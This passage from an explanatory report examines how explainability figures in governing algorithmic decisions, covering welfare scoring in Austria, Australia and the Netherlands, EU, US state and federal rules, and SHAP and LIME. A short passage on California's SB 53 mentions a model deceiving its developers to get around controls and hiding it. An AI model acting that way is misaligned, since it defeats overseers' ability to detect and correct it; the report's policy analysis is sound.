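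The formula was a logistic regression. Like Smart Check, it added up fixed weights and converted the total into a probability. In 2018 its developers, Jürgen Holl, Günter Kernbeiß and Michael Wagner-Pinter, published the weights for one of its many variants. Being a woman counted −0.14, being 50 or older −0.70 and having a health impairment −0.67. Caring duties counted −0.15, but only for women.

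Anyone could see the minus sign next to "woman" in the weights, which caused a public argument that a neural network probably would not have caused. Critics called it discrimination. Johannes Kopf, who heads the AMS, defended the formula, saying that it described a labour market in which women do worse and that the AMS needed to recognise a disadvantage in order to help.

Both sides could be right about different women. A person belonged to the high group if they had at least a 66% chance of working for three months within the next seven. If the published weight applied to that estimate, a man with a 67% chance would be in the high group, while an otherwise identical woman would have a 64% chance and be in the middle group, where she could expect more support. But the low group was for people with less than a 25% chance of working for six months within two years. A similar deduction could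 move a woman from just above that threshold into the low group, and she could lose access to expensive training. To know whether the deduction helped or hurt her, a woman would need to know which threshold she was near and what the AMS offered on each side of it.

The formula also left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing, which the AMS expected advisers to consider. The legal dispute was about whether they would do so. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system unless the AMS could find a proper legal basis for it. The authority thought the law on the AMS was too general to permit this kind of profiling, and worried that some advisers would simply adopt the result. A lower court lifted the ban that December because the final decision belonged to the advisers.

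Three years later, and two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It applied the reasoning from SCHUFA and held that the AMS score could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined which group a person was placed in, even if an adviser formally made the choice. The lower court had not established how much weight advisers would give to other facts, so it had to hear the case again.

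In September 2025 the lower court sided with the AMS. It found that advisers always interviewed people first, were trained to judge their prospects and could correct the score, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. But the AMS had never introduced the system nationwide, so the court had no long record of how often busy advisers would overrule it.

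The AMS gained little from winning in court. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had deleted all the data in 2020 because of the ban, losing work worth about €2.5 million. Kopf ruled out reviving the project and said that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. The governance failure was in setting the rules, as Austria took five years to decide whether its employment service could use a formula that critics had been able to read since 2018.

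### Dividing by 26

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than a statistical model. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, compared the income people had reported to it with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

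But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income was A$26,000, which the system averaged to A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. The person was entitled to A$550 a fortnight, but the system calculated 550 − 0.5 × 900 = A$100. Over 13 fortnights, the A$450 difference would add up to a debt of A$5,850 for someone who owed nothing.

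Readability did help people see what was wrong. A lawyer could find the flaw by comparing the calculation with the statute, whereas finding the bias in Smart Check required data on outcomes. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt.

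The scheme continued even though some people saw the flaw, because they had no power to stop it and those with the power did not use it. The government did not appeal against the tribunal rulings, so it avoided a binding judgment from a higher court and went on averaging other people's incomes. Many recipients did not know how Centrelink had calculated their debts, and had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove them. The government conceded only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged a debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid.

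In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, described the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The failures were in hearing challenges, correcting the system and holding people accountable. These would have been failures with any kind of software, but opacity is hard to blame for them because the government's own lawyers had understood the calculation from the start.

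A challenge to a simple calculation can work much better than this. News.at's *Nach Urteil* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the AMS announced it would pay about €135 million in extra benefits to more than 100,000 people. One low earner had gone to court because the AMS had calculated her benefit by deducting from her former wage a 3% insurance contribution that she had never had to pay. The agency applied the result of her case to everyone affected, whereas in Australia people who won at the tribunal generally got relief only from their own debts.

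### Rotterdam and the price of access

Rotterdam also used boosted decision trees to score welfare recipients for fraud risk, but its model was not readable. In Smart Check, each tree used one input, so anyone could plot that input's total effect. Rotterdam's trees could combine several of more than 300 inputs, so the effect of being a parent, for example, could depend on a person's age, language and address. The inputs included caseworkers' notes on clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended benefits for hundreds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

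Journalists could do little with a general description of a government algorithm. They needed the model file, the code and the training data, and Feathers recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that getting them took nearly two years. The journalists sent requests to governments across Europe, but only Rotterdam handed over a model file, after a year of negotiation. It released the training data by accident, inside the source code of some charts.

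With all three, the reporters were able to change one fact about a person at a time, such as whether they had children, and record how the score changed. They also showed that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. So access let outsiders find serious faults in a model that nobody could read, but it came too late for the people the city had investigated. Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the reporters published.

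Amsterdam answered a similar request at once. European data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city. City staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The arrangement would work just as well for a neural network, because the testers need only scores, outcomes and group membership.

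Amsterdam was proud of the project and confident that it was fair. Its wish to be accountable probably explains both its choice of a readable model and its quick reply, so the EBM was not the only reason for the city's openness. In the United States, agencies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. Feathers describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, obtained contracts that required a vendor to test its fraud-detection software but could not get the test results.

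A simple system can also escape scrutiny for a long time. More than 100 Dutch municipalities spent two decades scoring benefit recipients with a spreadsheet and a script, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. Working as a taxi driver or living in a low-income neighbourhood counted as a sign of risk. Once reporters had the files, they could reconstruct the calculation and let readers try it. Amsterdam had used this scorecard before it built Smart Check.

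### Two readings of Amsterdam

Smart Check can be read as a case where readability failed to make a system governable. Amsterdam chose an explainable model, removed suspect inputs, consulted experts and tested for bias, but still could not defend the system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. On this reading, the city applied every responsible-AI tool to a project that was a bad idea from the start.

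The other reading is that the process worked. The city tried a model on fewer than 1,600 real applications, found it was unfair and dropped it after a few months. Robodebt ran for over four years, and Rotterdam used its model for at least three.

The second reading is right about the city's decision to stop, but it gives readability too much credit. The city found the bias by having staff reinvestigate flagged applications and then comparing groups, which it could also have done with Rotterdam's model. It stopped because a politician with the power to end the project was unwilling to defend it. Readability helped in smaller ways, by letting benefit recipients object to particular inputs and letting reporters build an imaginary applicant to see how each detail changed the score. This made the system easier to challenge, and Rotterdam's recipients had nothing like it until Rotterdam had abandoned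 its model.

The first reading is also incomplete, because it compares Smart Check with perfect fairness. When the city dropped the model, it went back to caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but repeatedly postponed it. If the caseworkers' bias is worse than the model's was, dropping the model may have left applicants no better off.

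Some critics consider the comparison between readable and opaque systems irrelevant. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that the organization wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants agencies to stop using them before any ban takes effect. Fifteen clear graphs will not reassure someone who thinks the state should not score welfare applicants at all, although the graphs may make it easier for that person to explain what they object to.

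### What these cases cannot show

Smart Check, the AMS formula and Robodebt are famous because they went wrong. They show that a readable system can still be hard to govern, but not how often that happens or whether it happens more often to readable systems than to opaque ones.

Suppose a country has 1,000 readable systems, of which 20 fail badly, and 100 opaque ones, of which 10 fail badly. A journalist who collected every scandal would find twice as many involving readable systems, although the opaque systems failed five times as often (10% against 2%). The real collection is probably more skewed, because people can find and explain faults more easily in systems they can read. People could see that Robodebt's averaging was wrong without a leaked data file, but similar faults in opaque systems may never become public.

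Amsterdam is a partial exception. Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents in January 2023, before the pilot, so it did not choose the case for its outcome. But it was especially interested in the city because the project was unusually careful, and one case cannot provide a failure rate. Amsterdam also did not pilot an unreadable model alongside Smart Check, so nobody knows whether such a model would have been less fair, or whether the city would have noticed the unfairness.

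To estimate failure rates, researchers would need to start with a list of systems compiled before anyone knew how they would perform, and follow all of them. The Dutch Algorithm Register could provide part of such a list, and Amsterdam entered Smart Check in it before the pilot. But agencies write their own entries, so researchers would have to collect the results themselves. Smart Check's entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

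## What laws and regulators ask of explanations

Amsterdam could have told any applicant exactly how Smart Check calculated their score. Many laws now require organisations to give some explanation of an automated decision, whether or not anyone can understand the system behind it. Regulators rely on these explanations mostly to help people respond to a refusal or to help professionals judge a recommendation. For frontier models, which are the hardest to understand, the main rules rely on testing, documentation and incident reports instead.

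### Policy documents up to 2023

In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed what governments in the EU, the United States and the UK had published about explainability since 2018. They read official announcements, reports, laws and technical standards, identified common themes and compared them with research on how explanations work in practice.

Nannini and colleagues found that policymakers treated explanation mainly as a way to manage the risks of AI, but often had only a coarse idea of what it involves. There was no agreement on what counts as a valid explanation, or on whether organisations could produce one for everybody who needs it. The researchers worry that this vagueness leaves too much to the companies providing the explanations, and lets a company advertise its ethics without changing what it does.

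Attention to explainability varied even within the EU. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission made "explicability" a principle of trustworthy AI. The group wanted people to be able to understand what a system can do, what it is for, and how and why it produces its outputs. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI barely mentioned explainability. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes recommendations from UNESCO and the OECD that connect explanation with the ability to challenge a decision, but neither is binding.

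The 2023 review is qualitative, so it can't provide an estimate of what share of AI rules depend on explanations. It also predates the final version of the EU's AI Act. Since then, legislators have specified more clearly who owes an explanation to whom, but they have postponed some of the duties and narrowed others before they took effect.

### What a refused person can ask for in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22, which was at issue in the SCHUFA case, allows an organisation to make solely automated decisions only if the person consents, a contract requires it or a law allows it. People can then generally ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

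Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The GDPR's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but a preamble is not binding by itself. Nannini and colleagues thought its articles set no minimum for what an explanation must contain and risked giving people only the illusion of a remedy.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated them a poor credit risk. The court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation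 would be enough.

The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could easily do this with its loan score by telling an applicant who scored 14, with two years in the job and high debt, that three years in the job or debt below a third of income would have brought approval.

The bank could produce the same kind of statement for its neural network by rerunning the application with one fact changed at a time. If lowering the debt raises the estimate from 0.74 to 0.82, the bank knows that lower debt would have taken the applicant past the 0.80 cut-off. But the network uses 200 facts, so many changes might have the same effect, and the ruling leaves the bank a lot of room to choose which to mention.

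A readable formula is therefore neither enough nor necessary for this purpose. A three-line points table with defined terms may well be simple enough to satisfy the court, but a published regression with 80 terms probably would not.

The ruling also limits companies' use of trade secrets to withhold explanations. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose to the person. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a credit bureau can itself be required to give this explanation when lenders rely heavily on its score.

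These rights have a large gap because they apply only when a decision is solely automated. If a loan officer really reconsiders each case, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant may not be able to demand the logic behind the score the officer looked at.

### Four duties in the AI Act

The AI Act fills some of that gap. It separates the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Four of its articles on high-risk systems deal with understanding:

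| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What they should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Authorities and the bodies that assess systems | Technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions, and a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its outputs |
| 14 | Provider and deployer | Staff who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, override it and stop it |
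| 86 | Deployer | The person affected | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

If a bank bought its neural network from a software company, the company would have to document how it built and tested the network and tell the bank how to interpret an output such as 0.74. The bank would have to give its loan officers the training and authority to overrule the network. A refused applicant would deal only with the bank.

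None of the four articles requires an interpretable model. Prajescu and Confalonieri read the Act as favouring systems that are transparent by design over explanations produced afterwards. That reading seems too strong, since Article 14 refers to the available interpretation tools and methods, which leaves room for explanations produced afterwards.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. It covers most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. The right applies to decisions based on the system's output, even if a loan officer makes the final choice. The explanation must cover "the main elements of the decision," which might require a bank to say why the system's estimate was low or, much less informatively, only that a low estimate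 led to the refusal.

The EU has postponed most of these requirements, including Articles 11, 13 and 14. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

It is harder to say when Article 86 will start to matter. It is in a different chapter of the Act, which the law firm's summary does not list as postponed. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably have to argue about whether any system qualifies yet. Until December 2027, the GDPR looks like the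 safer basis for requesting an explanation.

The preamble to the amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Opacity did not cause the delay, since companies with fully interpretable systems were also waiting for the other standards.

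Explanation is also a small part of what the Act requires for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, test accuracy and monitor the system after release. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows both providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. This supports the kind of group comparison that exposed the problems in Smart Check. The same amendments let smaller companies submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, so inspectors may have less to read.

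### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that turns someone down to give the specific principal reasons or tell the person that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes acceptable ways to pick the reasons when a lender uses a points score. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Another is to compare them with the average among all applicants. Here is how both might work for the applicant who scored 14, with invented averages:

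| Factor | This applicant | Average of people who scored 15 or 16 | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in the job | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Payment record | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Debt | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

If the bank compares the applicant with people who just passed, the applicant falls short only on debt, so the bank would give debt as the reason. If it compares the applicant with everyone, the applicant is 3 points short on job tenure and 2 points short on debt, so the bank would list job tenure first. Both letters would be accurate, and the score is completely readable. But an applicant who received the second letter might wait another year to build up job tenure when paying off debt would have been quicker.

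The commentary also allows the bank to write "length of employment" without saying whether it was too long or too short. But the bank has to disclose the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. If the bank gave 3 points to people who applied before noon, and missing those points was a principal reason for a refusal, it would have to tell the applicant that the time of day had counted. The applicant could then complain about the rule.

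In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) came close to banning unexplainable models in lending. It wrote in a circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. The bureau did not rule out post-hoc explanations, but warned that lenders would have to check that these were accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

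The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duties it interpreted remain, because they come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for complex models. A lender can still face a claim for giving a false or vague reason, but the CFPB's published warning that complexity is no excuse is no longer in effect.

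The law relies on explanation most clearly in these notices. They help applicants correct mistakes in their records or improve their chances next time, and having to write down a reason may make it harder for lenders to discriminate. But even if every letter were accurate, the letters would not reveal that a bank refuses women more often than men.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. When high-risk AI contributed to an important decision against someone, the old law would have required the organisation that made the decision to describe its reasons, how much the AI contributed and what data was used. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless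 a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about credit, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care or essential public services. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The deployer must also offer a simple way to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

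Suppose a letting company rejects an applicant partly because of a neural network's score. It might write: "We did not offer you the flat. Software rated how likely applicants are to pay rent on time, and we gave its rating substantial weight." On a plain reading, this notice describes the decision and the software's role, but the applicant would not know whether the problem was income, an old debt or a mistake in someone else's records. A bank must give more detail, because federal credit law requires the principal reasons. The Colorado law lets a lender use its federal notice to comply with both laws if the notice contains everything each law requires.

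The tenant may ask for a person to review the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. The law requires that the reviewer have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the software's output, its limitations and its intended use. The reviewer therefore has a stronger right to know these factors than the tenant, who has to argue the case. The tenant can correct wrong personal data but not the score.

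The definition has little to do with opacity. The bank's three-line loan score would count as covered software if a program calculated it and the bank relied on the result. Calculators and some spreadsheets are exempt. The loan score and the neural network would lead to the same kind of letter.

Colorado's attorney general must still settle the law's details in rules due by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should get at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The cover letter to the draft rules states only that the attorney general will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, objects that the law exempts many industries and notes that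 only the attorney general can enforce it, so a rejected tenant could not sue.

California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states and shows that California's rules require more explanation but cover fewer systems. A Californian can ask how the software processed their information, including its parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. But the rules apply only to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in data, and only when software makes the decision without human involvement.

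California requires that a human reviewer know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision for the review to count as human involvement. A letting company that met all three conditions would not have to give its tenants any of the explanations in these rules, and could instead explain the software to its own staff. This could improve decisions if the staff have time to think about each case, but a rejected tenant would have less information than if the software had decided alone.

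### Medical software that shows its basis

American law on medical software uses explanation in a similar way, as a condition for avoiding heavier regulation. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
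- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, and not to patients.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and shows the doctor the guideline it followed, the test results it used and a warning that the patient's record contains no information on allergies. The doctor can check the recommendation against these, so the program may fall outside device regulation. If it gave only the drug's name, it would fail the fourth condition and count as a device. The maker might then have to show the FDA that the program is safe and effective.

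Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, the maker should help the professional do this review by describing the software's purpose, the data it needs, its test performance and its limits, and by explaining its method in plain language. A model that learned from data can meet these expectations in principle, because the FDA does not require the doctor to trace every calculation. Software for urgent decisions generally does not meet them, because a doctor has no time for the review in an emergency.

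The same guidance relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More products can therefore avoid device regulation if doctors can review the basis for their recommendations, which makes this fourth condition more important.

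A model that analyzes X-rays fails the first condition no matter how clearly its results are explained. Its maker can still sell it if it passes device review, which requires evidence of how well it performs. The FDA thus treats explanation partly as a substitute for its own scrutiny. An opaque product can be sold legally, but it has to go through that review.

This division is sensible if doctors check the recommendations. But the condition only requires that the software enable them to check, and on a busy ward they may not. Being able to read the guideline doesn't protect a doctor who accepts every suggestion without opening it. Few trials have tested how AI devices affect patients' outcomes, so neither route guarantees that anyone has looked closely at the results.

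### What bank supervisors want to know

Bank supervisors care about explanations for another reason. If a bank's model underestimates losses, the bank may hold too little capital and fail. Researchers at the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, examined this problem in their September 2025 paper *Managing explanations*.

They found that supervisors seldom demand explainability by name and mostly imply it through general guidance on managing model risk. A bank must document how a model works, have independent staff challenge it, and show that it suits its purpose. These tasks are easy enough for the points table, much harder for a neural network, and hardest for a language model from an outside company that does not share its details.

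The paper suggests that supervisors let banks use complex models that are harder to explain if those models perform better and the bank manages the extra risk. Safeguards could include closer monitoring, better control of data and a person who can step in. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of lending or set a minimum for the results.

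Suppose a standard formula requires a bank to hold €100 million of capital, but the bank's neural network calculates that €60 million is enough. With a floor at 70% of the standard amount, the bank would have to hold €70 million. Nobody would need to find out why the network's estimate was so low, but the floor would not help if €70 million also turned out to be too little.

Here explanation is one means of controlling risk, and supervisors can accept less of it if other controls are stronger. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that overseers need to understand how a system reaches its outputs. The tradeoff is easier to accept for a bank's capital than for a refused loan applicant, because a supervisor can offset an unexplained error by requiring a larger capital buffer, but the applicant still wouldn't know why they were refused.

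### Rules for frontier models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. According to a European Parliament briefing, the Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that official standards would.

The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. A company that signs the code has to identify the severe risks its model might pose, test for them, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and report its conclusions to the EU's AI Office before release. It also has to report serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The chapter does not require the company to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

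Under the code, evaluators should have access to a model's internal activity where appropriate, and one possible safety measure is making the model's written reasoning transparent. But these are options within a system of testing and reporting.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works much the same way. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

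One kind of incident that developers must report is a model deceiving them to get around controls, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer can report the deception only after noticing it. If the model hides it well, this law gives the state no other way to find out.

With these rules, legislators have begun to govern the most opaque systems without requiring anyone to understand them, which could be taken as evidence against the opacity claim. But legislators could not sensibly require explanations that no developer knows how to give, so the lack of a requirement does not show that they think understanding is unnecessary. Amodei opposed compulsory scans of models partly for this reason. If researchers learn to detect hidden objectives reliably, there would be a strong case for requiring companies to look for them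 in a future version of either set of rules.

For now, explanation duties across these laws are strictest for decisions that concern one person and use a limited number of facts, as in lending. These decisions are also the easiest to explain.

### Explanations in place of disclosure

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, think that legislators' interest in explanation has a drawback. They distinguish a logic of disclosure, under which outsiders see the documents and data for themselves, from a logic of communication, under which whoever holds the information describes it and keeps the original hidden. They argue that explainability belongs to the logic of communication and has begun to replace disclosure.

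The bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant that high debt was the main reason. The applicant would not learn from this that the bank had approved other people with the same debt, or that it had set the pass mark higher in some branches. The bank chose what to explain, and nobody outside could check the explanation. If a law treats the letter as sufficient transparency, the bank can also use it to justify keeping the points table secret.

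Busuioc and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a learning algorithm used by the tax authorities disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Some who tried to challenge the results learned that officials could not access the inputs either, and officials reportedly justified decisions by saying that the algorithm had made them. Most of the victims could not have analysed the algorithm's files themselves, but journalists, lawyers and campaigners can do this for others and raise the alarm, as the reporters in Rotterdam eventually did.

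Their argument applies well to the Colorado law. The letting company writes the description that the rejected tenant gets, and may withhold trade secrets if it tells the tenant it has done so. The law doesn't give even the person who reviews the decision a right to see the model's weights or source code. The AI Act is a mixed case because the technical documentation it requires reveals a lot to authorities but is not public.

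It is less clear that explanation causes the secrecy. Busuioc and colleagues rely on theory and a reading of the AI Act as the Commission first proposed it, and they do not measure the effect. Colorado's history suggests a different cause. Its 2024 law required companies to give reasons but also protected trade secrets. When legislators weakened the duty to give reasons, they did not open the software to the public in return. Lobbying by companies that want to reveal as little as possible would account for both the weaker duty and the continued secrecy.

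The Dun & Bradstreet ruling also shows that a right to an explanation can weaken secrecy. Because the person was entitled to a meaningful explanation, the company had to let an authority or court examine the information it wanted to protect.

Disclosure alone would serve individuals badly. The court in that case ruled that a formula alone was not enough because people could not be expected to work out what it meant for them. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment on Colorado's draft rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can find out what was wrong with it. A tenant who receives 30,100 weights and a list of data sources would still not know that the software has confused them with someone of the same name.

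Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure is not sufficient, but argue that it has to come first because nobody can test an explanation without independent access to the facts. This seems right for regulators and journalists, who want to find patterns across thousands of decisions, but less so for the person who has 30 days to find another flat. That person needs a specific reason straight away, and needs somebody else to have enough access to the system to catch the company if the reason is false.

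## Whether explanations do what regulation expects

A tenant or borrower who gets a false reason for a refusal may spend a year fixing the wrong problem. Regulators therefore expect explanations to reflect accurately how the model reached its decision. They also expect explanations to help staff catch the model's errors, to help affected people contest decisions, and to remain reliable even if the company providing them tries to hide something. Researchers have done many experiments on whether explanations are accurate and whether they help people catch errors, but much less work on whether they help anyone win a challenge.

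### How SHAP and surrogate trees work

SHAP, a widely used method for explaining models that people can't read, starts from the gap between one applicant's estimate and the average estimate. It then divides that gap among the facts about the applicant. Suppose the bank's neural network gives past applicants an average estimate of 0.86 and gives one applicant 0.74. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the network uses only debt and job tenure:

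| Facts about the applicant that SHAP fills in | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.86 |
| Debt only | 0.78 |
| Job tenure only | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.74 |

If SHAP fills in debt first, debt lowers the estimate by 0.08 and job tenure lowers it by another 0.04. In the other order, job tenure lowers it by 0.02 and debt by 0.10. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives −0.09 for debt and −0.03 for job tenure. These add up to the whole gap of −0.12.

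The real network uses 200 facts, which have far too many possible orders to try them all, so the software must approximate. To leave a fact out, it typically replaces the applicant's value with values from other applicants. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the network's outputs for altered copies of an application. Because the alterations are random, two runs can give different explanations for the same decision.

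A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that the bank trains to predict the network's decisions instead of whether applicants will repay. Suppose the network refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the tree's predictions match its decisions 94% of the time. Of the 600 mismatches, 400 might be people whom the network refused and the tree would approve. The tree would then provide no reason for 40% of the refusals, although the bank owes every refused applicant one.

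### When methods disagree

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that the people using them resolve the disagreement with improvised rules of thumb. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME and two versions of SHAP on German credit data. The methods mostly agreed about the length and size of a loan, but sometimes disagreed even on whether a fact counted for or against the applicant.

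In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model from a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Across the applications they examined, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important facts but ranked them differently. LIME ranked owning a home first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender that must give its principal reasons for a decision could therefore give different reasons depending on which method it used.

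An explanation can also describe the model accurately and still mislead. SHAP ranked a previous default 16th of the 17 inputs in Pratama and Tseng's model. The model relied heavily on the loan's grade, which already reflected the borrower's credit history. A letter based on SHAP could give a poor grade as the reason without mentioning the old default that had caused it.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

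Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which methods best suit the Act's explanation duties. They rated ten common methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, and weighted each property by how strongly they thought an article required it. Here are their ratings of two methods on the properties that matter for Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision:

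| Property | Weight | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only facts that influenced the output | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Leaves out no fact that influenced the output | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Is hard to manipulate | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Is short | 1 | 3 | 3 |

They divide each rating by 5 and take weighted averages for faithfulness (the top two rows), robustness (the next two) and complexity (the last). SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity. These average 0.80, the highest score for Article 86, while LIME scores 0.40. SHAP also comes first for the articles on technical documentation and on information for deployers and the staff who oversee a system.

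These scores rate properties that researchers have documented for each method. They do not measure compliance in practice, and Sovrano and colleagues warn against treating them as proof of compliance. They took their first estimates from ChatGPT and changed every one after reviewing the literature. A method that lacks a property entirely still gets 0.2 for it, because the lowest rating is 1 rather than 0. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness apply to exact calculations, but a bank with 200 facts would have to use an approximation.

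An applicant also may not be able to use a result that scores highly. SHAP produces a list of numbers, and somebody still has to turn "debt, −0.09" into a sentence.

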